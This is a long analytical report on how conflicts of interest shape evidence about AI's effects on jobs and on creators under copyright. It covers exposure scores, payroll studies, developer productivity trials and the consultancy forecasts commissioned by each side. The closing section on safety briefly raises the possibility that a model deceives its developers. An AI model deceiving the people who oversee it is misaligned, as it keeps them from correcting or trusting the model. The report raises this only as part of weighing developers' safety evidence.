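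Other Anthropic research is less reassuring. For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic economists interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude, who described few layoffs but reduced hiring. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, reported that the company had been hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff. By August, its interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. They also reported that sales per representative had risen, but heavy demand for a company's product would raise sales whatever tools its staff used.

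OpenAI's economists examined how more than 1,800 researchers used ChatGPT in a summer pilot. Those surveyed estimated that the same work would have taken nearly twice as long without AI, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* (2026). OpenAI published the result alongside plans to give more researchers free access. An earlier OpenAI report that AI saves workers 40 to 60 minutes a day also relied on users' own estimates. People can think AI saved them time when it slowed them down, as a trial of software developers discussed below found.

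OpenAI has also published usage data that do little to help it sell to businesses. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), which its economists wrote with academics, reported that by mid-2025 more than 70% of messages were unrelated to work.

### How researchers build a task-exposure score

The usual way to score an occupation's task exposure has four steps:

1. Take the list of tasks for each occupation from O\*NET, the US database.
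2. Rate each task. A common test is whether AI could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. The rater may be a person or a language model.
3. Add up the exposed tasks, often giving more weight to the important ones, to get a share for the occupation.
4. Multiply by the number of people in the occupation, or count every worker whose occupation scores above some threshold.

The share of jobs counted as exposed to AI depends heavily on how exposure is rated. Suppose a bookkeeper has ten equally important tasks. A rater thinks AI could do six, an AI company's customers use it for two, according to the company's logs, and bookkeepers themselves say it could do four. Their exposure is then 60%, 20% or 40%. A report that counts every job above 50% as "at risk" would include all bookkeepers under the rater's score and none under the others. Anthropic compared measures of these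 three types and found that theoretical scores were generally highest, workers' own ratings were in the middle, and scores from usage were lowest.

Even a high score doesn't necessarily mean a lost job, because an employer may use the time saved for more bookkeeping or find that the remaining tasks still need a full-time person.

### When a company's model does the scoring

In the January edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) explained that it produces its basic measures by asking Claude questions about anonymised transcripts. Some questions are fairly safe, such as whether a conversation was about work or personal matters. Others require Claude to judge its own performance, and a model that makes a mistake may also fail to detect it.

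Suppose Claude succeeds in 70 of 100 conversations, then reviews them and recognises all the successes but only 12 of the 30 failures. It will report 88 successes. Scoring more conversations would not remove this bias. If a better model recognised 24 of the 30 failures, measured success would fall from 88% to 76% even though the work had not changed.

Using Claude to score customers' conversations has the advantage that no employee has to read them. Anthropic could keep that advantage for most of the data and still check the scores on a small sample from customers who had agreed to it. A model from a competitor, which would have no reason to favor Claude, could score the sample, as could working accountants, lawyers and programmers. Anthropic could then publish how often their scores agreed with Claude's.

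### Forecasters and investors

Consultancies usually combine exposure scores with guesses about how fast companies will adopt AI. In *The economic potential of generative AI* (2023), McKinsey estimated that the technology could add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy. It also expected half of today's work activities to be automated between 2030 and 2060, with 2045 as the midpoint. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so forecasts of large gains and approaching automation both help it find clients. The 30-year range fairly reflects the uncertainty, but it also means that nobody can show the forecast to be wrong until 2060.

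The bank Goldman Sachs predicted in the same year that AI would raise GDP by 7% over ten years, or about 0.7% a year, according to Equitable Growth (2026), a US research organisation that focuses on inequality. If the 7% applies to the whole world economy, then worth about $100 trillion, the gain is around $7 trillion, or 1.6 to 2.7 times McKinsey's estimate. Both organisations benefit from interest in AI, so the difference between their estimates comes from their assumptions.

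In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026), who work for the investment firm Apollo Global Management, measured occupations' exposure to AI with Anthropic's usage scores instead of theoretical ones. They compared changes in pay and employment after 2023 in high-exposure and low-exposure occupations, using data on 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They found a 6.7% "decline in real wage growth" in the high-exposure occupations and no detectable effect on employment.

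The paper's wording is confusing, but it puts the total loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. That is 6.7% of a salary of about $72,000, so the finding seems to be that pay was 6.7% lower than it would otherwise have been. The largest fall, 24.3%, was among service workers. It is hard to believe that AI cut their pay by nearly a quarter in about two years without affecting their employment. Low-paid Americans' wages rose unusually fast after the pandemic and then more slowly, which could produce a similar pattern.

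Anthropic's interests matter to this study as well as Apollo's, because Anthropic decided which conversations to sample and how to match them to occupations. Any error in those choices carries over into Apollo's wage estimate.

### Payroll and government records

The most influential study in the debate is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) of Stanford University. They used records from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider, and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 16% relative to that of less-exposed workers of the same age. Employment of experienced workers was stable.

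The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, with data up to June, found that the gap had grown to 19%, mainly because companies were hiring fewer young people, not dismissing more. It found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

The 19% is a relative figure. If employment in less-exposed occupations rose from 100 to 110, a 19% gap means that employment in exposed ones fell from 100 to 89. The gap would be the same if exposed employment stayed at 100 and less-exposed employment rose to 123. A headline saying that AI has destroyed 19% of young people's jobs would therefore be wrong even if AI caused the whole gap.

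ADP supplied the data, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, supplied the funding. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in the *Fortune* article *'It's not going away'* that Brynjolfsson and ADP's chief economist were building a live dashboard to track the effect. ADP gets publicity whatever the result. The researchers have more at stake because they are known for raising the alarm early.

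The revision includes several points that make its findings less alarming. The gap shrinks after allowing for education, some of the trends began before generative AI, and the pattern is stronger in ADP's data than in national surveys. The three researchers describe their results as early indicators, not proof that AI is the cause. These admissions deserve more trust than the headline figure because they weaken the researchers' own case.

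Findings from government data are mixed. A US Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), found that employment among new graduates from the most AI-exposed subjects was initially 5 percentage points lower and their earnings 13% lower. Part of the earnings loss came from graduates taking jobs in lower-paying sectors. But *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found that unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026 had not risen significantly relative to that of older graduates or of young people without degrees.

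Both results could be right. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop counts as employed, so the loss shows up in earnings but not in the unemployment rate. Fairlie and Wu also used a household survey in which recent graduates are a small group, so a moderate rise in their unemployment could be hard to tell from chance.

The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre that former Biden administration officials helped found, published its latest analysis on 14 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026), the lab found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment. Changes in the mix of occupations had not clearly followed the arrival of AI either.

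Random errors in a measure of AI use tend to hide a real effect. If half of the variation in the measure is noise, a simple comparison will find only about half of the true effect, which may be too small to detect. The lab's first edition, in 2025, used measures from OpenAI and Anthropic. An AI company that publishes noisy scores could therefore unintentionally make AI look harmless in someone else's research.

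For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys on chatbot use to official Danish records of workers' pay and hours. They found almost no effect on either. Their evidence covers only the first couple of years after ChatGPT's release, and employers in Denmark may behave differently from those in the United States. OpenAI now lists Humlum among the first researchers in its Economic Research Exchange, a programme that supports outside economists. That can't have influenced the earlier study, but it is relevant to future ones.

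Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) worked with California's employment agency on *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, which follows AI-related job losses through unemployment insurance claims. No AI company controls those data. But claims come from people who have lost a job, and a graduate who was never hired usually can't make one. If AI mainly reduces hiring, as the Stanford research and Anthropic's interviews both suggest, the tracker could show little change while young people's job prospects got worse.

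### A campaign group counts the studies

TechEquity, an American advocacy group that campaigns on workers' rights and housing, reviewed 28 of the studies that news articles and opinion pieces cite most. TechEquity's *AI & Jobs* sorted them into three groups:

| Conclusion | Studies |
|---|---|
| AI is causing or will cause significant job losses | 13 |
| Unclear whether, when or how AI will replace jobs | 13 |
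| New jobs and opportunities will offset any losses | 2 |

More than half of the 13 studies that found job losses used an AI model to judge which tasks AI could do, sometimes the same model being assessed. TechEquity also objects that exposure scores treat a job as a list of separate tasks, and that an employer may not replace a worker just because AI can do some of the work.

These are good objections, but the count is weak evidence of what AI is doing to jobs. Journalists prefer dramatic findings, so the 28 most-cited studies are not a fair sample of the research. The group of 13 also mixes forecasts with measurements of what has already happened. TechEquity says the most rigorous studies were also the most uncertain, which would be more convincing if the people rating the methods had not known the conclusions.

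TechEquity has a stake too. It wants workers to believe they can influence how employers use AI, and its review ends by saying that the idea of AI as unstoppable is convenient for companies. Evidence of heavy job losses would make its campaign more urgent, while uncertain evidence supports its claim that nothing is inevitable. It also tells readers they needn't wait for researchers to agree before acting, so its advice would be much the same whatever the studies showed.

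Brookings, a research organisation in Washington, reached a similar view without the campaign message. Its review found current research on AI and the demand for labour inconclusive. Most of that research ranks occupations by exposure and then compares their employment trends, so a mistake in the ranking affects the results.

### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

In December 2025, *Wired* reported that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms, including job losses, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, resigned in September. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), he wrote in a farewell message that the team was caught between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company.

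Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in an internal message that the company should talk about hard subjects, but that as the leading company putting AI into the world it was expected to take responsibility for the outcomes. A spokesperson told *Wired* that OpenAI had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, and that the team studied disruption as well as benefits.

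Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* adds that Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, who manages the company's relations with governments and the public. It also reports that Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's policy research until 2024, had complained that it was hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him.

Much of this account comes from anonymous sources and from people who left unhappy. Cunningham joined METR, the evaluation group, and later helped to analyse OpenAI's pretraining record. OpenAI's reply doesn't settle the matter either, because a team can publish more papers while dropping the unwelcome ones. The reporting line is easier to judge, because a research team that answers to the head of public affairs has a conflict of interest whether or not anyone has blocked a paper.

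OpenAI could answer the charge by listing every economic study it has started, with the date and what became of it.

OpenAI's arrangements for outside researchers raise the same concern. The company says its Economic Research Exchange aims to produce "credible, independent evidence", but its request for proposals asks researchers to share interim findings with its own economists and to coordinate publication "through the agreed OpenAI review path". The review may be meant only to protect users' privacy. Still, in the survey by Barrios and colleagues, trust fell most when a company both supplied the data and had the right to review the research, so OpenAI would do well to state exactly what the review allows it to change or block.

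### Which way does an AI company's interest point?

AI companies can have reasons both to predict job losses and to play them down. In May 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Such a warning can lead to regulation and public anger, but it also promotes the product to employers as a replacement for staff. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to win rules that would suit it. Playing down job losses gives governments less reason to intervene but makes the product sound less powerful.

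Executives also change their emphasis. Equitable Growth notes that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote about AI's potential to bring growth to developing countries in October 2024 and warned of "unusually painful" disruption in January 2026. Anthropic's own model is less alarming than that warning. In *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, unemployment in 2030 stays within its historical range even if AI doubles normal growth, and knowledge workers' pay and prospects suffer only if growth is faster than any in history. His prediction and the model can both be right, because entry-level office jobs are a small part of the workforce, but they leave readers with very different impressions.

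An open letter of July 2026 shows how hard it can be to separate interests from expertise. More than 200 economists and AI researchers signed the four-sentence letter, which says that leaders "must act now" to prepare for AI's effect on the economy. ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) counted 16 Nobel laureates among the signatories, while BNN Bloomberg's *Over 200 experts call for urgent action to tackle AI’s economic impact* (2026) counted 15. Some executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which produced the payroll study, organised the letter.

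The letter hardly goes against the executives' interests. It says that AI may cause a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution, which they also tell investors, and its call for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" commits their companies to nothing specific. Most signatories do not work for AI companies, so their agreement counts for more, but it is not 200 separate pieces of evidence, because many of them will have read the same few studies.

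When it is unclear which way a company's interest biases its estimate, the bias-adjustment method described earlier leaves the estimate unchanged but widens its margin of error. Suppose an analyst thinks a company is equally likely to exaggerate job losses by 10 points or to understate them by 10. The expected bias is then zero, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Discounting every alarming forecast from an AI company, or every reassuring one, assumes knowledge of the company's motives that outsiders rarely have.

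How far to trust a claim about AI and jobs depends partly on its audience. A claim that AI can replace staff is most suspect in a sales presentation, and a claim that jobs are safe in evidence to lawmakers. A company that tells customers its product will halve their staff but tells a parliament it will only assist workers should have to explain the difference.

### A worked weighing: does AI speed up programmers?

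Experiments on software developers let readers compare results from interested and less interested parties. In 2023 researchers reported that developers with GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, finished a task in about 56% less time than those without it. Three of the four researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft. In 2025 METR found that 16 experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they had expected it to make them 24% faster. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) compares these results and warns that studies funded by GitHub may have a sponsorship bias.

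The experiments differed in more than who funded them. GitHub's participants were 95 freelance programmers who each wrote the same small web server from scratch. METR's participants worked on real tasks in large software projects they had known for years, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. They also had newer AI tools than GitHub's participants.

METR repeated its trial with late-2025 tools and published the results in February 2026. Developers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. The standard errors in the table are the width of each 95% range divided by 3.92.

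| Experiment | Time saved with AI | 95% range | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, 2023 | 56% | 21% to 89% | 17 |
| METR, 2025 | −19% | −39% to −2% | 9 |
| METR, 2026, original developers | 18% | −9% to 38% | 12 |
| METR, 2026, new recruits | 4% | −9% to 15% | 6 |

GitHub's result and METR's first one differ by 75 percentage points. Nobody has measured the sponsor effect in studies of AI tools, so an analyst has to use estimates from medicine. Selective reporting accounted for about a quarter of the published benefit of antidepressants, and Oostrom's sponsor effect was about half of psychiatric drugs' average advantage. If bias made up a quarter to a half of GitHub's 56%, it would account for 14 to 28 points, or at most a little over a third of the gap.

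Results can also differ widely between studies whose backers have similar interests. Farrag cites a randomised trial by Google, which also sells AI coding tools, that found a 21% speedup. Google's result and GitHub's are 35 points apart. METR's two results for its original developers are 37 points apart, even though METR ran both trials. The most likely reasons for that change are newer tools and practice in using them.

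However, the age of the tools can't explain why GitHub's result was so much better than METR's first one, because GitHub's developers used the older tool. Differences in the tasks and the developers are better explanations. An AI assistant can easily write a small, standard program of a kind that has thousands of published examples. It is less helpful to someone who knows a large codebase by heart and must check each suggestion against it.

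Now suppose a manager wants to know how much time experienced developers would save on existing software with recent tools. METR's 2026 results are the closest match. Weighting the two groups by one over their variance gives

(18/144 + 4/37.5) / (1/144 + 1/37.5) = 7%,

with a 95% range of about −4% to 18%. The manager can then add GitHub's experiment in three ways:

| How the manager treats GitHub's result | Its share of the weight | Pooled time saved |
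|---|---|---|
| At face value | 9% | 11% |
| Less 14 points for funding, with a standard deviation of 14 | 6% | 9% |
| As above, with a further standard deviation of 35 for different tasks, users and tools | 2% | 7.5% |

The 35 comes from the gap between GitHub's result and Google's. It widens the uncertainty but doesn't move the estimate, because GitHub's easy task makes its figure too high for this purpose and its older tool makes it too low. Once the manager has allowed for the differences in the work, doubling the funding correction to 28 points, with a standard deviation of 28, would change the final answer only from 7.5% to about 7.2%.

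A flaw in METR's own trial matters more. Many developers told METR they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and these were probably the tasks on which AI helps most. If they made up a third of the work and AI would have saved 40% of the time on them, the true average saving would be about 18% (⅔ × 7 + ⅓ × 40), not 7%.

METR's interests deserve the same attention as GitHub's. It studies the dangers of powerful AI, and its work looks more urgent if AI is speeding up software development. Its 2025 result went against that interest, which is a reason to trust the result. Its 2026 result served that interest, but METR called the estimate unreliable and changed its experiment's design.

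### What would settle the question

Experiments like these show whether AI saves time on a task, but not what employers do with the time. To find that out, researchers need to know which businesses use AI and what then happens to their hiring and pay. AI companies have the first piece of information and governments have the second. Monroe (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, maps what the US government already collects. A statistical agency could join the two sets of records as follows:

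1. Every large AI company gives the agency its monthly usage figures for each business customer, but not the content of any conversation.
2. The agency matches the customers to official payroll records, which show who joined, who left and what each person earned.
3. Outside researchers, with no funding from the companies, publish their questions and planned analysis and then work on the matched data inside the agency's secure system.
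4. The agency's staff check that the results do not identify anyone. The companies see the findings when everybody else does and have no right to review them beforehand.

All the large providers would have to take part, because a business that switched from Claude to ChatGPT would otherwise appear to have stopped using AI. The payroll records should show hiring separately from departures, since most of the evidence for an effect on young workers concerns people who were never hired. Some use would still be missing, such as employees' use of personal accounts on their phones.

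Matching the records would not by itself prove that AI caused a change. Companies that adopt AI early may be growing faster than others, or already planning to cut staff. An AI company could help by offering free licences to a few thousand businesses and letting the agency choose by lot which get them now and which get them a year later. Any difference in hiring between the two groups during that year would be due to the licences or to chance.

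## AI and copyright: what rights holders and technology firms forecast

AI developers train their models on copies of books, songs, pictures and news articles, often without paying for them. Authors' and publishers' organisations want developers to buy licences. Technology companies want a copyright exception for text and data mining, the use of software to analyse large amounts of material, which usually involves copying it. British law has such an exception only for non-commercial research. Both sides have paid for economic forecasts to support their case, so the dispute is a test of whether the truth emerges when studies come from parties with opposing interests.

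### A forecast of creators' losses

CISAC is the international confederation of collecting societies, which license their members' works and pass on the royalties. It hired the consultancy PMP Strategy to estimate what generative AI would cost creators. In December 2024, CISAC announced in *Global economic study shows human creators’ future at risk from generative AI* that 24% of music creators' revenue and 21% of audiovisual creators' revenue was at risk by 2028.

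These percentages compare 2028 with a forecast for 2028 without generative AI, not with today. PMP Strategy's *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI* (2024) forecasts that music royalties would grow from €11.8 billion in 2023 to €15.8 billion in 2028 without AI. With AI, they would be €3.8 billion lower in 2028, at €12.0 billion, which is still slightly more than in 2023. Five years of almost no growth, before allowing for inflation, would hurt composers, but anyone who heard that a quarter of their revenue was at risk would probably expect it to fall by a quarter from today's level.

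To reach the €3.8 billion, the consultancy split royalties by source, projected each one to 2028 and multiplied it by the share that AI music would displace:

| Source of royalties | 2028 without AI (€bn) | Share displaced | Loss (€bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 6.9 | 30% | 2.07 |
| TV and radio | 3.5 | 22% | 0.77 |
| Live and background music | 4.2 | 21% | 0.88 |
| CD and video | 0.4 | 21% | 0.08 |
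| Other | 0.7 | about 0 | 0 |

Nobody had measured the shares in the third column, so PMP Strategy estimated them from interviews and workshops with collecting societies and industry experts. It validated its assumptions with the societies and CISAC's own team. Its interview list includes 21 collecting societies, eight technology organisations (including Microsoft and Google) and the streaming service Deezer. Collecting societies know better than almost anyone where royalties come from, but they also gain if governments expect large losses. CISAC writes on its website that it commissioned the study "to show the enormous value" of copyright works to AI companies. This wording suggests that CISAC expected a high value before the study began, though it may have written the description after seeing the results.

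PMP Strategy assumed that AI music would take 20% of traditional streaming platforms' revenue in 2028, or about €10 billion, all of it at the expense of human-made music. Assuming that all of it comes from human-made music is less extreme than it sounds, because subscription services generally divide a pool of money according to streams. AI tracks with 1% of the streams therefore get about 1% of the pool, even if people play just as much human music as before. The assumption fails if platforms stop paying for AI tracks on the same terms. The 20% figure has little support. The consultancy pointed out that 41 of Spotify's 100 most-followed playlists are mood playlists such as "Morning Coffee", whose listeners may not care who made the music, but that count doesn't measure how much people listen to them.

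The audiovisual forecast is weaker. It puts the loss at €4.5 billion out of €22 billion in revenue, but the collecting societies' records cover only about €0.8 billion of that revenue and €0.1 billion of the loss. For nearly all the rest, the consultancy assumed what share of production budgets goes to directors and screenwriters, and assumed that AI would cut directors' income by 15% and screenwriters' by 20%. The forecast loss for translators and adapters is 56%.

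Both forecasts include losses but no gains. They omit income from licensing works to AI companies, the time creators save by using AI tools, and the savings to film producers and shops that buy cheaper music. The music forecast also omits some possible losses, such as work a singer loses to a clone of their voice, because it covers only the royalties that collecting societies handle. The net effect on creators could therefore be better or worse than forecast.

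More seriously, PMP Strategy did not estimate what any change in copyright law would achieve. CISAC used the result to demand transparency rules and protection for creators' rights. But a song generator trained entirely on licensed music would still compete with composers, so the €3.8 billion is the cost of that competition, not the amount a stricter law would save.

### Streaming since the forecast

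According to a chart in the study, AI tracks would displace 5% of streaming revenue in 2025 and 18% in 2028. Steady growth between those years would put 2026 at about 8%. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026), Deezer reported that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days, but that they make up only 1–3% of streams. On that platform, the forecast looks roughly three to eight times too high. In 2025, up to 85% of streams of AI tracks were fraudulent, usually generated by bots to collect royalties. Fraud that a platform fails to catch still costs musicians money, because the royalties come out of the same pool.

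Deezer's figures do not refute the whole forecast. Deezer labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, so its users come across fewer of them than they would on a service that put them in playlists. Most of the forecast also concerns music in films, shops and social media posts, which Deezer's figures do not cover. Streaming accounts for only about €0.9 billion of the €3.8 billion forecast loss, so if AI tracks took 3% of streaming revenue everywhere in 2028 instead of 20%, the total loss would still be about €3.0 billion, or 19%.

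Deezer has its own reasons to publish these numbers, since the large number of AI uploads makes its filter look necessary and the small AI share of streams makes its policy look effective. It also needs the goodwill of the record companies that supply its catalogue. Its figures depend on how well it detects AI music, and small shares are sensitive to error. If Deezer wrongly flagged 1% of streams of human-made music, a true AI share of 1% would be reported as about 2%.

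Creators' royalties have kept growing. GEMA's *CISAC Global Collections Report 2025* (2025), a release from the German collecting society, put them at €13.97 billion across music, film, visual arts, literature and drama. This growth is little evidence about AI's effect so far, because the forecast losses come mostly in later years. Music royalties for 2026 will be a better test. PMP Strategy expected them to reach €14.0 billion without AI, though a shortfall could have other causes.

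### A forecast of gains from looser rules

Microsoft's *written evidence (AIC0012)* to a House of Lords inquiry argued that businesses should not need a licence to analyse data they can lawfully access, including public web pages. Microsoft also commissioned Public First, the consultancy behind Google's £400 billion figure, to estimate the economic effects of different rules. Public First forecast that AI would contribute £510 billion to British GDP in 2035 under a broad exception, and £290 billion, or 43% less, if the law required licences for all copyrighted content. It forecast that an exception that let rights holders opt out, with transparency rules for developers, would lead to a contribution £60 billion smaller than under the broad exception.

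As in its report for Google, the consultancy based its estimate on the tasks in each occupation, but it also judged how much AI's help depended on outside data or specially trained models. It then assumed that stricter rules would restrict the data, delay the release of new models and make ordinary AI assistants work less well.

None of the four scenarios keeps the current law, and the £220 billion is the gap between the best and worst of them, so it does not measure what Britain would gain by changing the law. British companies can already buy the leading American models, although the law normally requires permission for commercial copying. In the worst case, they would get new models later than companies in the EU, and their AI assistants would be worse at routine tasks. That could happen if Britain applied its copyright law to models trained abroad, but it is a prediction about how American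 companies would react.

The loss is a share of AI's assumed benefit, so it also grows with that benefit. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the UK government's impact assessment of the policy options, used an estimate by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that AI adoption could add £55–140 billion to the economy in 2030. Losing 43% of that would cost £24–60 billion, though the comparison is rough because the years differ. Public First also wrote that a quarter of the benefit could be lost, but did not explain how that fits with 43%.

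Public First acknowledged that its model leaves out licensing income, which it expected to rise as the rules got stricter. It judged that other effects were unlikely to make up for the lost GDP, but it did not estimate them. The climate forecasts for the American oil industry also left out one side of the account. Here the omission matters less than the size of the claimed gain, £220 billion. The creative industries contributed £146 billion to the economy in 2024, of which £62 billion came from software and computer services, a category that includes AI developers. If the gain were really £220 billion, losing all of the remaining £84 billion would not cancel it. If the gain were a tenth as large, losing about a quarter of the £84 billion would be enough to cancel it.

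The report also overstates how many businesses use specialised text-and-data-mining tools. Public First's survey found that 19% do, which it equated with over a million businesses. To reach a million, it must have applied the 19% to all of Britain's roughly 5.5 million businesses. About three-quarters of those have no employees, and the survey excluded them. Among employers, 19% would be about 270,000. Even that is probably too high, because the sample had about as many large companies as tiny ones, and large companies use the tools more. In the report's conclusion, Public First also writes that "almost half" of the companies using these tools worry about legal risks, although the survey found 39%. Neither figure seems to affect the GDP forecast, but both make the issue look bigger.

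The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade body for technology companies, commissioned *Estimating the impact of a TDM exception* (2025), which estimates the exception's effect on British investment over 12 months. Its weakness is that it drew on a survey of AI developers and investors, many of whom would benefit from the exception. Restaurant owners had a similar interest when researchers asked them how a smoking ban would affect their takings.

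### How each side answered the other

In March 2026 the News Media Association and two other publishing bodies released a review they had commissioned from Oliver & Ohlbaum. The firm found that neither of these studies, nor a third by a think tank, the Centre for British Progress, had assessed the effect on creative businesses. It also objected that all three ignored the growing market for AI licences and treated copyright as the main obstacle to AI, when shortages of skills, energy and computing power matter more. The objection about licences is strong, since Microsoft itself reportedly pays authors $2,500 a book under a deal with the publisher HarperCollins.

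The trade body replied the same day, in *Oliver & Ohlbaum’s attack on UK AI sector research* (2026), that the studies estimated specific impacts and that the reviewers wanted every study to "boil the ocean". A narrow estimate is legitimate if its users treat it as narrow. But Public First concluded that an exception was "in the best interests of the whole of the UK economy", and a model that omits the creative industries' losses cannot establish that.

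The review's purpose was to find faults, and the publishers' announcement gives no estimate of what an exception would cost creators. It cites the £146 billion contribution of the creative industries but doesn't mention that 42% of it comes from software and computer services.

CCIA's *AI and copyright economic impact approach* (2025) asked the government to assess costs and benefits under the same scenario. This is good advice for both sides. If American developers will keep training on British works in the United States whatever Britain does, a British copyright exception would take little licence income from creators, but it would also do little to bring the training of leading models to Britain. A campaign that assumes one future for costs and another for benefits can make almost any policy look good or bad.

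### How the government weighed the evidence

On 18 March 2026, the UK government published an impact assessment of four policy options, as Parliament had required, alongside its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ministers had previously preferred a copyright exception with an opt-out, but they now chose no preferred option and put no monetary value on any of the four. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard called the report "essentially a pause and reset".

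The UK government used neither side's headline forecast in the assessment, but it did use survey answers from the technology side, with caveats. It reported Public First's finding that 39% of companies using text-and-data-mining tools saw legal risks as a barrier to using more AI, but noted that copyright might not be the cause. An official survey suggested that it seldom was, since only about 1% of businesses said that copyright risks were delaying or preventing their use of AI. Public First's figure covers all legal risks and works out at about 7% of businesses (39% of the 19% that use such tools). The government also noted that the trade body's members largely support an exception, and that the link the trade body had found between flexible copyright and AI investment did not prove that one caused the other.

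The assessment was less careful with rights holders' evidence. It repeated a musicians' society's finding that 99% of the creators surveyed said AI developers had scraped their work without consent, without cautioning readers about who ran the survey or who responded. It later mentioned a survey by an artists' collecting society in which only 22% had identified that developers had used their work and 63% were unsure. Developers seldom publish lists of their training data, so it is hard to see how 99% could know. Many may be right, but the figure is better evidence of what creators believe than of how many had their work scraped.

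The most useful part of the assessment compares each option against two possible futures. In one, developers keep training abroad without paying for publicly available works. In the other, court rulings or better technical barriers make them buy more licences. A broad British exception would cost creators less in the first future than in the second, because developers would already be using their work abroad, but it would also attract less AI investment. Each side's potential gains and losses in Britain therefore depend partly on American court rulings, which neither commissioned forecast took into account.

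The government also had an interest. It wants both industries to grow, and it avoided a dispute with either by declining to estimate the monetary effect of any option. It has left those estimates to later research, including a cost-benefit study that the culture department has commissioned from an economic consultancy. The consultancy will need to show how its estimates differ between the two scenarios.

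### What independent researchers have found

A 2025 study by Samuel Goldberg and Tai Lam, which the UK government cites, comes closest to directly testing AI's effect on a creative market. They examined an online image marketplace that began to accept AI-generated work. Sales rose, but the number of human artists selling there fell. These results support the rights holders' claim that AI displaces creators, but also show a gain to buyers that CISAC's forecast of losses left out. The study covers only one marketplace, and artists who leave it may sell elsewhere.

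The assessment also includes research on copyright law itself. One cross-country study found that technology and hardware companies spend about 5% more on research in countries with flexible "fair use" rules. That is much smaller than a 43% loss, but the two figures measure different things, and countries with such rules may also differ in other ways. A theoretical model by Yang and Zhang partly supports each side. In the model, looser copyright improves AI models without discouraging creators when plenty of data already exists, but it holds back later models when data is scarce, because creators produce less.

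Academics also take sides. In the Bennett Institute for Public Policy's *AI, copyright and the UK's creative industries* (2025), Cambridge researchers urged the government to reject the opt-out exception, arguing that unregulated AI would not guarantee growth. They made this case by argument rather than measurement. The university's AI initiative, ai@cam, which was a partner in the work, asked the government to commission research on how AI was affecting creative workers.

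### Did the conflict help?

Competition between the two sides' studies exposed some important omissions, mainly in the technology companies' studies, because publishers had paid someone to look for them. It did not narrow the range of estimates, because the two sides were estimating different things. CISAC's figure is what creators worldwide would lose to AI in 2028, and Public First's is how much British GDP in 2035 would depend on the law. An analyst cannot average them or say how far apart they are. Useful competition also requires each side to be able to publish what the other left out. Neither could easily do so, because developers know what they trained on and what they paid for it, while collecting societies know which royalties are falling.

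Streaming platforms could test CISAC's assumption about displacement. A platform could add AI tracks to mood playlists for a random half of its listeners and compare how much human-made music each half played. The comparison would show whether AI tracks replace listening or add to it. The platform would also need to publish the share of royalties that AI tracks received, because under a shared pool musicians can lose money even when nobody listens to them less. Outside researchers should check the detection software on tracks whose origin they already know.

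Collecting societies could use their existing records to publish quarterly royalty figures for background music, social media and low-budget television, where CISAC forecasts that AI will spread fastest. If those royalties fell relative to royalties from live concerts, which AI is unlikely to replace, that would support the forecast.

The best evidence on the technology side's claim would come from places that have changed their rules. The EU, Japan and Singapore all have exceptions that cover commercial text and data mining. Researchers could compare AI investment, model release dates and creators' incomes there before and after each change with those in similar countries that kept their rules. Developers could also give a statistical agency the prices and terms of their licences in confidence. The UK government put the global market for AI training data at £2.2 billion, about 1% of what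 investors put into AI in 2024. That is a small cost for developers now, but the estimate doesn't show what they would pay if they had to license everything they use.

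## AI safety: developers' assessments of their own models and campaigners' warnings

In AI safety, the developers hold most of the records, whereas in the copyright dispute each side held records that the other lacked. Whether a model might deceive its developers or help someone build a weapon depends on its training and on how it behaves inside the company, and the company decides who sees evidence of either.

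### Where safety evidence comes from

Developers publish system cards with new models, describing the tests they ran on them. Some also publish risk reports, in which they argue for a conclusion about how dangerous their models are. Developers want to release and use their models, so they benefit from a conclusion that the risk is low.

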